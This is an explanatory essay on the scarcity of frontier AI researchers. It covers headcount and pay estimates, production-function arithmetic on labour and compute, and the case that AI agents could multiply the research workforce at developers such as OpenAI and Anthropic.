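# The scarcity of frontier AI researchers and whether AI can multiply them

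## How frontier AI research is done and how researchers are counted

Frontier AI research is the work of finding, testing and implementing changes that make the next leading AI model better than the last. Most of it happens at frontier developers, the few companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train models at or near the best current level. They need very large amounts of computing power ("compute") and people with unusual skills. They have also begun to give a growing share of the work to agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps, running code and using tools, while a person supervises more or less closely.

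Whether AI agents can make up for a shortage of researchers depends on what researchers do and what resources their work uses besides their time.

### From an idea to a training run

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The phases come from *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI modelled its scheme on O*NET, the US catalogue of about 1,000 jobs and the tasks they involve. It split the six phases into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). Epoch AI calls the result a first attempt, based on existing literature and brainstorming.

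In a hypothetical example of how the phases fit together, a team suspects that a different mix of training data would make the next model better at mathematics.

Somebody first has to decide that an idea deserves some of the team's time and compute. Making that decision takes people but hardly any compute. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities, and that high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote between January and August 2026.

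The team then designs the test by deciding which data to add, how large a model to try it on, what to compare the result with, and how big a gain would count as success. This step is also mostly thinking, though a poor design wastes compute later.

Building means writing code and assembling datasets. The team needs filters to select the new data, an evaluation to measure mathematical skill, and software to run the test on many machines. In Epoch AI's 2024 interview study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, researchers described hypotheses as quick to form and slower to implement, though both steps were crucial. Building requires far more labour than experiments, and agents were adopted early for this work. In January 2026, research and infrastructure code was the largest category of agent work at OpenAI.

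Running the test takes both people and compute. The team trains several small models, some on the old mix and some on the new one, and every run occupies chips that other teams want. Compute used to test ideas is called experiment compute, to distinguish it from the compute used for a final training run or for running the agents. Somebody also has to watch the runs. Epoch AI's list includes catching problems during a run and keeping large clusters of machines working. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes watching over a large training run as particularly tricky, involving rules of thumb and interventions on the fly.

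If the models trained on the new mix score higher, the team has to analyse the result. The gain might be noise, some of the test questions might have leaked into the new data, or the effect might vanish in a much larger model. Analysis takes people, and it also takes compute when more runs are needed. Finally, the team communicates its findings, which takes almost no compute. The most important audience is the colleagues who decide what goes into the next big model.

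If the small test succeeds, the team repeats the sequence at a larger scale, and a change that also works there goes into a core training run. OpenAI points out that a failure at any step can hold up the entire loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments.

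The most important skill when the team decides and when it analyses is research taste, the ability to choose which problems and experiments are worth doing and which results to trust. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also includes knowing when an approach is a dead end. In the invented case, taste leads a senior researcher to back the data mix over twenty rival proposals and to distrust a gain that appears on only one benchmark. Taste also saves compute. If all experiments use the same amount of compute, a researcher who finds the right one on the third try uses a third as much as one who finds it on the ninth.

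### Counting people and agents

The number of human researchers depends on how "researcher" is defined. OpenAI uses the term for any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Outsiders often have only a company's total headcount, which Cunningham and colleagues warn may not match the number of researchers. They ask developers to publish staff figures split by seniority and role.

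Agents are harder to count. OpenAI measures their effort in agent-workdays of eight hours' running time each. In mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Eight hours of running time might produce what a person does in a week or nothing usable, so this ratio does not mean that the workforce had quadrupled.

A better measure is the effective number of researchers, meaning how many unaided researchers a developer would need to match what its people and agents produce together. Cunningham and colleagues base the agents' part of this number on the amount of compute that runs them and an adjustment for how capable they are. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that, around the point where AI can do all of AI research, a developer could run the equivalent of 20,000 copies of a top research scientist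 at 50 times human speed, which comes to a million human research scientist equivalents.

More copies and faster copies are not equivalent, although the multiplication treats them as if they were. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, distinguishes serial uplift from parallel uplift. Serial uplift of 3 means that AI is as useful as having all researchers work three times as fast at everything, while parallel uplift of 3 means that it is as useful as having three times as many researchers. Much research has to happen in order, because the result of one experiment determines the next, so faster researchers are usually more useful than additional ones. A staff of 1,000 who all work twice as fast therefore counts as at least 2,000 effective researchers, and probably more.

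### Task speed, researcher uplift and pace of progress

Public discussion of AI in research often confuses three quantities. Speed on one task is how much faster a researcher finishes a particular task with AI, such as writing a script in an hour instead of a day. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises one researcher's total useful output, including work that AI does not help with. The pace of progress is how fast a developer's models improve, which depends on labour, compute and data.

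The three can differ widely. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven METR technical staff saved time by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 13, but only on the tasks they did with a coding agent. Its author thought the true gain in productivity was substantially lower. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, while the company's index of model capabilities was rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Both Anthropic figures could be right, since they measure different things.

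A worked example shows how a large gain on individual tasks becomes a smaller gain in the pace of progress. The figures are illustrative, not measured.

If a researcher spends four hours of an eight-hour day coding and an agent makes coding ten times as fast, the same work takes 4.4 hours, with 0.4 for coding and 4 for everything else. If the researcher fills the rest of the day with more work in the same mix, output rises by 8 ÷ 4.4, or about 1.8 times. Under Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, the part of a job that does not get faster limits the gain on the whole, so even infinitely fast coding would only double this researcher's output. Half is a reasonable share for coding. It is roughly the median among the people Kwa asked, and in Epoch AI's 2024 interviews some researchers described their work in ways that implied capable coding agents might automate half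 of their hours.

Now suppose that every researcher at the company gains as much, that the company's compute stays fixed, and that labour enters progress with an exponent of 0.5, so that the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of labour. A tenfold gain in coding speed, which multiplies labour by 1.8, then raises the pace by about 35%. (Kwa uses a similar rule, credited to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, with an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute.) If the company also doubled its compute over the same period, the pace would rise to about 1.9 times its original level, and an outsider who saw only that total might credit the agents with all of the increase.

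The unchanged mix of work is a cautious assumption, because a sensible researcher will use more code once it takes less time to write, for instance by testing ten variants of an idea where there was once time for only one. In a note on how workers switch between tasks, METR (2026) therefore distinguishes three measures of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster the work of a pre-AI day now goes, which is 1.8 times in the example. Uplift on new tasks compares the time today's work would have taken without AI with the time it takes now. If the researcher still codes for four hours, those hours now produce what once took forty, so the day's work would have taken 44 hours, 5.5 times as long. The uplift in value lies between the two, provided that people divide their time sensibly. It is about 3.2 if value grows with the square root of coding output times other output.

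The 5.5 figure is the most likely to mislead, because some of the new work is worth little. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that someone does only because AI has made it easy. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year and tried to ask how much more value they created with AI, not just how much time they saved.

### How labour and compute combine

The square-root rule was one assumption among many about how research labour and compute work together. Economists describe such relationships with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Much of the debate about AI research uses the version with a constant elasticity of substitution:

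Y = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, L is labour and E is experiment compute. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour counts relative to compute. The important term is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

When σ is 0, the developer needs the two inputs in fixed proportions. Kwa compares them to left and right shoes. A factory that makes ten times as many left shoes but no more right shoes has no more pairs to sell. Similarly, a developer whose chips are all in use would gain nothing from more researchers.

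When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. An extra 1% of labour then adds the same percentage to output, however much labour the developer already has. Equal weights on labour and compute give the square-root rule. Each further researcher adds less than the one before, but output has no ceiling.

If the elasticity of substitution is between 0 and 1, adding labour cannot raise research output past a ceiling unless compute also grows. Above 1, either input can largely replace the other. The table shows research output relative to the starting point when labour grows and compute stays fixed. It assumes equal weights for the two inputs, and the numbers are again illustrative.

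| σ | Labour grows 1.8 times | Labour grows 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.35 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 30 |

The exact value of σ, provided it is above zero, matters little for a modest uplift, but the effect of a hundredfold increase, such as a million artificial researchers would bring, depends almost entirely on it. For comparison, the essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Cunningham and colleagues describe the one attempt they review to estimate σ for AI research as inconclusive.

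The same formula can describe a single researcher's day, with coding and other tasks as the two inputs. In the example above, the uplift is 1.8 if the two are needed in fixed proportions and 3.2 under Cobb-Douglas. The σ between these tasks is different from the σ between labour and compute, so coding might substitute quite well for other research work even at a company where labour substitutes badly for compute.

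### Four views of what is scarce

People disagree about what limits frontier AI research. Some say it is the number of skilled people, and that AI agents will lift this limit by doing the work of many more. Others say it is computing power, because every idea needs testing and extra researchers, human or artificial, would mostly wait for chips. Another group says it is good judgement, because agents can build and run more experiments but don't supply the judgement to choose them. And some say researchers are scarce mostly because access is limited, and that many more people could do this research if they could use the large computers that a few companies control.

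## The claim that only a few thousand people can do frontier AI research

Estimates of how many people can do frontier AI research range from fewer than 150 to hundreds of thousands. The low estimates mostly count people who could lead the training of a new frontier model, while the high ones count people who could do useful work on one if a company found them and gave them the resources. Both could be right. Whether a shortage of researchers limits progress depends a good deal on which group matters for it.

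### Estimates from 2017 to 2026

The first widely quoted figure came from Element AI, a Montreal start-up that estimated in 2017 that fewer than 10,000 people in the world had the skills for serious AI research. The New York Times repeated the number in an article quoted in Slashdot's *Tech Giants Are Paying Huge Salaries For Scarce AI Talent*. Element AI had searched for people active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years, according to IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018). In December 2017 the Chinese internet company Tencent published an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000, which counted people applying AI in industry as well as researchers.

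In February 2018, Element AI made a new estimate using LinkedIn profiles. It found about 22,000 people who had earned a PhD since 2015, listed subjects such as deep learning or computer vision, and could code. Without the 2015 cut-off there were at most 90,000, so the company had raised its estimate at least ninefold in about a year, mostly by changing the definition. IndustryWeek pointed out that the company had a reason to make talent look rare, because its services were more attractive to businesses that doubted they could hire experts themselves. Element AI's chief executive said the aim was to persuade governments and universities to train more people.

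Recent estimates are much lower because they count only people who can train large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Sloan's *‘Craziest talent war I’ve ever seen’* (2024) reports that Naveen Rao, the head of generative AI at the data company Databricks, told the Wall Street Journal in spring 2024 that there might be only a couple of hundred people with high-level experience of training such models and troubleshooting new AI systems. That December, in The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), Rao agreed with an interviewer's suggestion that fewer than 1,000 researchers were capable of building a new frontier model. The two figures don't conflict, since more people can help to build a model than have deep experience of the whole process. Rao also said that the supply of people who build and manage computing infrastructure was growing and that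 only top researchers remained hard to find, comparing the search for them to looking for the basketball player LeBron James.

Others in the industry gave similar figures in 2025. Several insiders told Fortune (2025) that the number was "fewer than 1,000." Cristobal Valenzuela, who runs the AI company Runway, thought only hundreds of people could train complex models, according to Slashdot's *In a Sea of Tech Talent, Companies Can't Find the Workers*. *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) gives an unattributed figure of about 2,000.

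The most detailed answer came from David Luan, who led research and engineering teams at OpenAI and the language-model effort at Google before running Amazon's lab for artificial general intelligence. In August 2025 he told Heath, in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, that probably fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge compute budget for training a frontier model. He said another 500 or so would be extremely valuable on a project that already had enough of those 150. Luan agreed when Heath suggested that the total was still under 1,000.

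A headhunter who goes by York put the number of people in China who can lead large-scale pretraining at 200. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. York's figure appears in Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a 2026 report on the Chinese market for AI researchers. A recruiter at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gave the figure some support, saying that the company's list of targets had a few hundred names when it began looking for core researchers in 2024.

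In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, put the workforce of each American frontier developer in the single-digit thousands. He was counting employees, not measuring how many people have the ability to do the research. Company figures support that range. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 during 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*.

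Many of these employees do no research. Epoch AI examined the job advertisements of OpenAI and Anthropic and found that sales and related work was the largest hiring category at both. But if only a third of the roughly 10,000 people at the two companies worked on research (a guess, for illustration), more than 3,000 people would be doing frontier AI research there, before counting Google DeepMind or anyone in China. The hundreds that Rao and Luan estimate must therefore be the people who could lead such research, rather than everyone who does it. "A few thousand" reasonably describes the number who do it now, although nobody has published a proper count.

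| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 150 | People to trust with a huge compute budget for a frontier model | Luan, 2025 | Heath |
| 200 | People in China able to lead large-scale pretraining | York, 2026 | Wallstreetcn |
| A couple of hundred | People with high-level experience of training large language models | Rao, spring 2024 | Sloan |
| Under 1,000 | Researchers able to build a new frontier model | Rao, December 2024, agreeing with the interviewer | The Verge |
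| About 2,000 | People able to push the boundaries of large language models | Unnamed, 2025 | Lazarus |
| Single-digit thousands per company | All employees of one frontier developer | Ball, 2026 | Hyperdimensional |

Everyone who supplied these numbers, except perhaps Ball, had a stake in the market for researchers. Headhunters profit from scarcity. Rao and Luan were hiring, and an executive who has just paid a lot for a few people has reason to believe they are irreplaceable. Luan was also, on any plausible reading, one of the 150. The estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because people in a small industry hear the same numbers.

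### Counting published researchers

Researchers who publish can be counted more systematically. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) counts authors at NeurIPS, one of the main academic AI conferences. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang used AI tools to trace the careers of more than 10,000 of them, about 40% of the total, and assigned each a country of origin based on where they earned their undergraduate degree. The method otherwise follows earlier editions by the think tank MacroPolo, which used a much smaller random sample.

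The study mainly compares countries. In 2025, 41% of the authors worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022. People with Chinese undergraduate degrees made up 57% of the total, up 11 percentage points, and people with American undergraduate degrees made up 13%. Of the Chinese-educated researchers, 69% worked in China, up from 57% in 2022. The United States still had a net gain of 2,145 researchers, while China had a net loss of 1,729.

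Ma and Yang regard NeurIPS authors as the elite of the field and the people most likely to advance the frontier of the technology, which is doubtful for frontier AI research. If 41% of the authors work in China, they number about 10,500, more than fifty times as many people as York thinks could lead a large pretraining run in China. Most people who can write a good paper have never trained a very large model. NeurIPS papers also exclude work that companies keep private. Google was the leading institution in the 2022 edition and Peking University in the 2025 edition. Chinese universities have certainly grown stronger, but the same change would appear if Google had just published less.

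In 2017, Element AI's first search covered seven years of academic conferences and found fewer than 10,000 people. Now a single conference has more than 25,000 authors in one year. The two counts used different methods, but the number of people doing publishable AI research has clearly grown a great deal. Estimates of the top group have not grown with it. The top group may have a skill that a larger research community does not produce. Or people may define the top group as those ahead of the rest of the field, in which case it will stay small however many others join.

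### Learning on very large training runs

One argument that the skill is really scarce is that few people get the chance to learn it. A student can learn to train a small model on a few chips, but much of what goes wrong in a frontier model appears only at a much larger scale. Chinese recruiters therefore look for "ten-thousand-card experience", meaning experience of training on 10,000 or more AI chips at once. Wallstreetcn reports that only a few large companies and top laboratories have the compute and data to provide it, and that very few people inside them get to direct a training run.

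Practice is also expensive. According to the same report, one complete experiment in training a large base model can cost tens of millions of yuan, or even more than 100 million (about $14 million). A wrong decision can waste more money than several researchers earn in a year, so a company has good reason to give the job to someone who has done it before, which keeps the group small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six companies each make two very large runs a year, and that five new people learn to lead a run each time. That would add 60 people a year, or 300 in five years, regardless of how many students take machine learning courses.

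Much of the knowledge never reaches a textbook. Chinese researchers speak of a model's "recipe", which covers its size, the proportions of different data, the order of the training stages and a large number of small tricks. Papers describe part of this. What they tend to leave out is the record of failures, such as which promising changes did nothing at scale and which early signs of trouble turned out to be harmless. Wallstreetcn compares the situation to the early semiconductor industry, where engineers could not fully write down in patents how they achieved good yields. In both industries the company appeared to own the technology, while a few dozen people actually knew how to make it work. (They can also take it with them to a competitor.)

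Luan gave another reason why few people learn the whole job. In ordinary software, one engineer can build the save function and another the cloud storage separately. A frontier model is a single product, and choices made in pretraining affect the later stages and the speed of the finished model, sometimes unpredictably. Someone who has worked on one part for years may therefore have little idea how to balance the whole. Luan thought model training had some of the worst diseconomies of scale in any field, except perhaps sports teams, and that a project did better with ten of the best people than with a hundred middling ones.

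The career of Liu Yu, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, shows how much investors value the experience. By 2024 Liu had taken a model through every stage from data processing to a finished product, using more than 4,000 chips, when even experience with 1,000 was rare in China. When Liu left to found a company, so many investors asked for meetings that most never got one.

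Liu's case also shows the weak point of the argument. In 2024, experience with a thousand chips marked someone as an expert, and two years later the standard was ten thousand. People who met the old standard still have their experience, but they now count as lacking the scarce skill because the largest computers have grown. This suggests that they lack only the chance to work on the new machines.

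### Scarce skill or scarce access

Luan estimated that few people know how to do frontier AI research, but called this counterintuitive because learning to do it takes so little time. Some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier, and had reached the frontier by working hard on the right problems with the right colleagues. Luan argued that AI research is so young that a newcomer who asks four or five questions in a row will reach one that nobody can answer, and can then become the world expert on it.

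Limited access explains the puzzle fairly well. If almost anyone with strong mathematics and programming could learn the work in three or four years, but only a few thousand people have access to a large enough computer and an experienced team, then the number of experts will depend on how many people can get that access. Luan expected the field to grow, but he thought the number of people on the best-funded projects would stay somewhat capped because each project can use only so many at once. He advised young researchers to avoid organisations that already had 3,000 people, where senior colleagues with ideas of their own would be ahead of them.

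Researchers behave as if compute were the scarce resource. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, once tried to hire a senior researcher from Meta. According to Entrepreneur's *CEO Says He Tried to Hire an AI Researcher from Meta*, the researcher told him to come back when he had 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that the large companies were then using. Srinivas estimated that this would cost billions of dollars and take five to ten years. But the anecdote is also consistent with talent being scarce, since a researcher with a rare skill would still want the machines needed to use it.

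OpenAI's residency programme comes closer to testing the claim. It takes people from fields such as physics and neuroscience, requires no formal qualifications, and pays them at a rate of $210,000 a year for six months of full-time work. Lazarus reports that nearly all residents who perform well receive a permanent offer, and that everyone offered one had accepted. So outsiders can become good enough for a frontier developer to hire within six months. But OpenAI admits only about 30 residents a year and holds them to the same standard in mathematics and programming as its permanent staff. The programme therefore shows that experience with AI is not essential at the start, but not how many people would succeed if there were 3,000 places. Directing a training run also requires much more than being good enough to hire.

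OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2025 that tens or hundreds of thousands of people were probably capable of this kind of work, and that some companies had decided to chase "a few shiny names", as Ma reported in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (2025). Those companies were betting that only a few algorithmic ideas stood between them and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that a modest group of researchers would find them. Like the headhunters, Altman was not neutral, because Meta was trying to hire OpenAI's staff at the time and it suited him to say that others could do their jobs.

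ByteDance's staffing gives some support to Altman. An employee told Wallstreetcn that the company deliberately keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that one can take over if a competitor hires the other. By this account, ByteDance has found more qualified people than it needs for one team in each area, though hiring them may have left fewer for its competitors.

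The evidence suggests that the two kinds of scarcity matter over different periods. A developer that wants to start a very large run next month has to choose among the few hundred people who have led one, and untapped talent can't help it in that time. Over four or five years, the supply depends mostly on how many newcomers get compute and good colleagues. Luan holds both positions for this reason, and considered high pay for experienced people rational because the next couple of years would matter so much.

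How much agents would help depends on which kind of scarcity matters more. If many people are able to do the work but positions are few, a developer could already hire more people than it does, and agents that only add labor would relieve a shortage it hardly has. If unwritten experience is scarce, agents will help only if they can acquire it too, for instance from a developer's records of its earlier runs.

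### What pay can and cannot show

Companies would hardly pay researchers tens of millions of dollars if they could easily find others, so pay seems to be better evidence of scarcity than anyone's estimate. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) roughly estimates that annual pay ranges from around $50,000 for a university postdoc to more than $30 million for the most sought-after researchers at frontier developers. Most of these superstars' colleagues earn about $1 million, less than a tenth as much. The figures for superstars come from news reports and are the least certain.

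Average pay at the leading companies is also high. OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 employees, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis reported in Fortune (2026). Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, or about $322,000 per employee, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Nearly two-thirds of that was stock. The total also includes benefits and payroll taxes, so it overstates what a typical employee takes home.

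The highest figures are reported offers, which may differ from what anyone received. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and more than that in yearly pay. Lazarus cites reports of Meta packages worth more than $300 million over four years, and Ma mentions one offer that reportedly exceeded $1 billion.

Wealth is a much worse guide than pay. At the price of Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, the shares behind its employees' options and stock awards were worth $232.5 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* divides that by 5,300 employees to get nearly $44 million each. That average is weak evidence of anyone's skill. According to Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, Andrew Benson, whose firm tracks stakes in private companies, said that joining early had mattered far more than seniority. He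 said a junior employee who arrived in 2023 or 2024 had probably done better than a senior one who arrived in early 2026.

Pay can also rise fast without a matching change in ability. In China, PhD students working as interns in core AI research earned about 10,000 yuan a month in 2024, and two years later the best-paid earned 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, according to Wallstreetcn. Pay rose roughly tenfold for people at the same stage of training as Tencent began hiring aggressively, several start-ups raised large sums, and they all competed with ByteDance for the same graduates.

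### The superstar effect

A hundredfold gap in pay need not mean a hundredfold gap in ability. The economist Sherwin Rosen described a "superstar effect," in which small differences in ability lead to large differences in income. It occurs when one person's work can reach a very large market and buyers cannot easily get the same result by hiring several slightly worse people.

Epoch AI illustrates the effect with sprinters and singers. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and few people remember who came second. Two slower runners can't replace the fastest one. But plumbers serve one customer at a time, so two decent plumbers can do more than one excellent plumber. American wages fit this pattern. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times the median for the occupation, while a truck driver at the same percentile earns only 1.4 times the median.

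AI research meets the first condition because a developer serves all its users with a handful of models, so an improvement that one researcher finds reaches every user. Rao gave the example of a former employee who had moved to OpenAI and written code that every request to its models ran through. Rao estimated that this person had saved $4 billion.

A tiny difference between two candidates can be worth a lot of money. Anthropic had revenue of about $35 billion in the year to September 2026, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Suppose the best candidate for a research post would make the company's models 0.1% more valuable than the second-best would, and that revenue rises in proportion. The difference is worth $35 million a year, about the top of Epoch AI's pay range. If a competitor of similar size wants the same person, the two companies may bid the salary up towards that amount,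 while the second-best candidate gets an ordinary offer.

The second condition is that two cheaper researchers can't do what the best one does. If they could, developers would stop bidding for the best one. Epoch AI thinks the condition holds because developers have limited compute for experiments. When only a few large experiments can run at once, a second good researcher with the same ideas adds little, and somewhat better judgment about which experiments to run is worth a lot. Coordinating a larger team also takes time.

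Pay therefore shows that companies think the best researchers are better than the next best and hard to replace with a larger number of them, but it doesn't show how much better. It is also some evidence of scarcity because, as Epoch AI notes, the effect weakens when superstars are common. A developer that already had fifty would gain less from one more. But the shortage could still come from a lack of access to large computers rather than a lack of talent. The pay gap between a superstar and a postdoc would be the same whether the postdoc was less talented or equally talented but had never been able to use a large computer.

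Epoch AI also lists reasons for high pay that have little to do with research ability. Top researchers know the results of costly experiments that competitors have not run, and a competitor may pay for that information. Many also manage teams. Developers that believe they are racing for an enormous prize may pay heavily for any small improvement in their chances, possibly more than it is worth to society. They may also misjudge how much individual researchers matter.

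The gap in ability may still be large. Epoch AI points out that if research requires several skills that multiply together, modest differences in each can produce large differences in output. Somebody who is 1.5 times as good as a colleague at each of six such skills would produce about 11 times as much. Nobody has a good way to check how large the gap is, because existing tests use small, isolated tasks, while frontier research involves enormous codebases, vague goals and a lot of coordination.

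The size of the gap matters for automation. If the best researchers really are a hundred times as productive as average ones, AI that matched the best would speed up research far more than AI that matched the average. If most of the gap comes from the superstar effect, the level AI has to reach matters less.

### What agents should do to pay

Changes in pay could eventually show whether agents replace researchers or make them more valuable. The two cases differ under the square-root rule, which says that research output grows with the square root of labour when compute stays fixed. The numbers here are illustrative and assume that companies pay researchers according to how much one more researcher would add to output.

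Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers. In the first case, it adds agents that do the work of 3,000 more without any help from people. Its research labour quadruples, so its output doubles. But each extra unit of labour now adds half as much as before, because four times as many units share the same compute. A human researcher is still one unit, so the value of hiring one more falls by half, and pay should fall with it.

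In the second case, the agents are useful only under a researcher's direction, and they allow each researcher to do the work of four. Labour has again quadrupled and output has again doubled. Each unit of labour is still worth half as much as before, but another researcher now brings four units instead of one and is therefore worth twice as much, so pay should rise. The developer makes the same progress in both cases, so an outsider who saw only its models could not tell which case applied, but researchers' pay would move in opposite directions.

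Agents might replace some researchers and make others more valuable. If they took over implementation and left the choice of experiments to people, ordinary researchers' pay would fall while pay at the top rose. Epoch AI predicts the rise at the top. It expects the superstar effect to strengthen, partly because more people will use AI and use it more heavily, and partly because research increasingly means managing large numbers of agents. People with deep research intuition and years of experience managing research should gain the most, and Epoch AI suggests that even $100 million a year might not be enough to hire them.

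Published figures so far show that pay is rising, but not why. Anthropic spent about 3.5 times as much on personnel in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, according to TechRadar, while its headcount grew to about 2.7 times its earlier level, according to IBTimes UK. Spending per employee therefore rose by around 30%. But much of that spending is stock, and the accounting cost of new awards rises with the company's value, regardless of what AI agents do.

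The Chinese figures are more informative about ordinary researchers. A researcher at a large company told Wallstreetcn that the minimum pay an ordinary algorithm researcher would accept had risen from over 1 million yuan a year in 2025 to over 2 million in 2026. If agents were already replacing these researchers faster than demand for them was growing, their pay should have fallen.

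## The case that AI agents can multiply the research workforce

Many people close to the AI industry expect the shortage of researchers to end because AI will do the research. In February 2026, Dean Ball predicted in Hyperdimensional that each frontier developer's effective workforce would grow within a year or two from single-digit thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands. Most of these workers would "neither sleep nor eat nor use the bathroom" and would become more capable every month.

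OpenAI had the most explicit plan. According to Ball, it expected to have hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" by late 2026 and a fully automated workforce in about two years. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

Ball asked readers to grant some assumptions instead of arguing for them at length. One was that AI research consists largely of tasks like optimising software and testing changes to training. Another was that much of this work is software engineering, which models were already good at. The case depends heavily on the second assumption, because if the hard part of research is choosing what to test, a very large staff of excellent programmers would help much less than Ball expected.

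The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes this case in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, the best models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in autumn 2026, OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

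Patel accepts the common objection that these systems prove things but don't ask deep questions or open up new fields, but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so they often value a new concept more than a long list of settled conjectures, whereas AI developers want any change that makes training cheaper or a model better, even if no theory explains it. Working through thousands of well-defined ideas would therefore be enormously valuable to developers, and it suits systems that combine persistence with a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields.

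Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier, since important parts of the idea were already known. If so, agents that have read the whole literature might find other combinations that people have missed. But it is much easier to see in hindsight which ideas belonged together. Testing an idea about training also takes more compute than checking a proof, because it requires a training run, and a success in a small run may not hold up in a large one.

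### From helpers to researchers

The simplest way for agents to multiply researchers is to take over parts of their work. AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Jack Clark of Anthropic. The tasks that remain limit the gain. As in the earlier example of an eight-hour day, a researcher who codes for half the day and keeps the same mix of work can at most double their output this way.

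A person can get past that limit by handing over whole tasks and directing several agents at once. The person's attention then becomes the scarce resource. One person can keep six agents busy if each needs ten minutes of attention for every hour it runs, and 48 if each needs ten minutes every eight hours. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why it matters so much how long agents can work unaided.

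That time was still short in mid-2026. In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam points out that OpenAI's models completed, without human help, only 86% of the company's internal research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. On METR's benchmark, by contrast, Anthropic's Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. The two sets of tasks differ, but real research was clearly harder for agents than the benchmark suggested.

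Developers are nevertheless spending heavily on this help. Patel reports that among the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use coding agents most, use rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. At $7,000 a day, 250 working days would cost $1.75 million, while Epoch AI estimates that a researcher at a frontier developer typically earns roughly $1 million a year. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though "led" still means that a person supervised at a high level. Naam notes that Anthropic recorded no tasks that AI had completed entirely alone.

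The largest gain would come if agents could work as researchers themselves, because the number of people would then stop limiting the number of researchers. Training a person takes years, but a developer can copy a trained model as soon as it has the chips to run another copy. Agents also work all 168 hours of the week, while a person normally works about 40, so 1,000 agents put in the hours of about 4,200 people, before any difference in speed or skill.

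Copying could also ease the shortage of people who have led a very large training run. If one agent learned to lead one, every copy of it could too.

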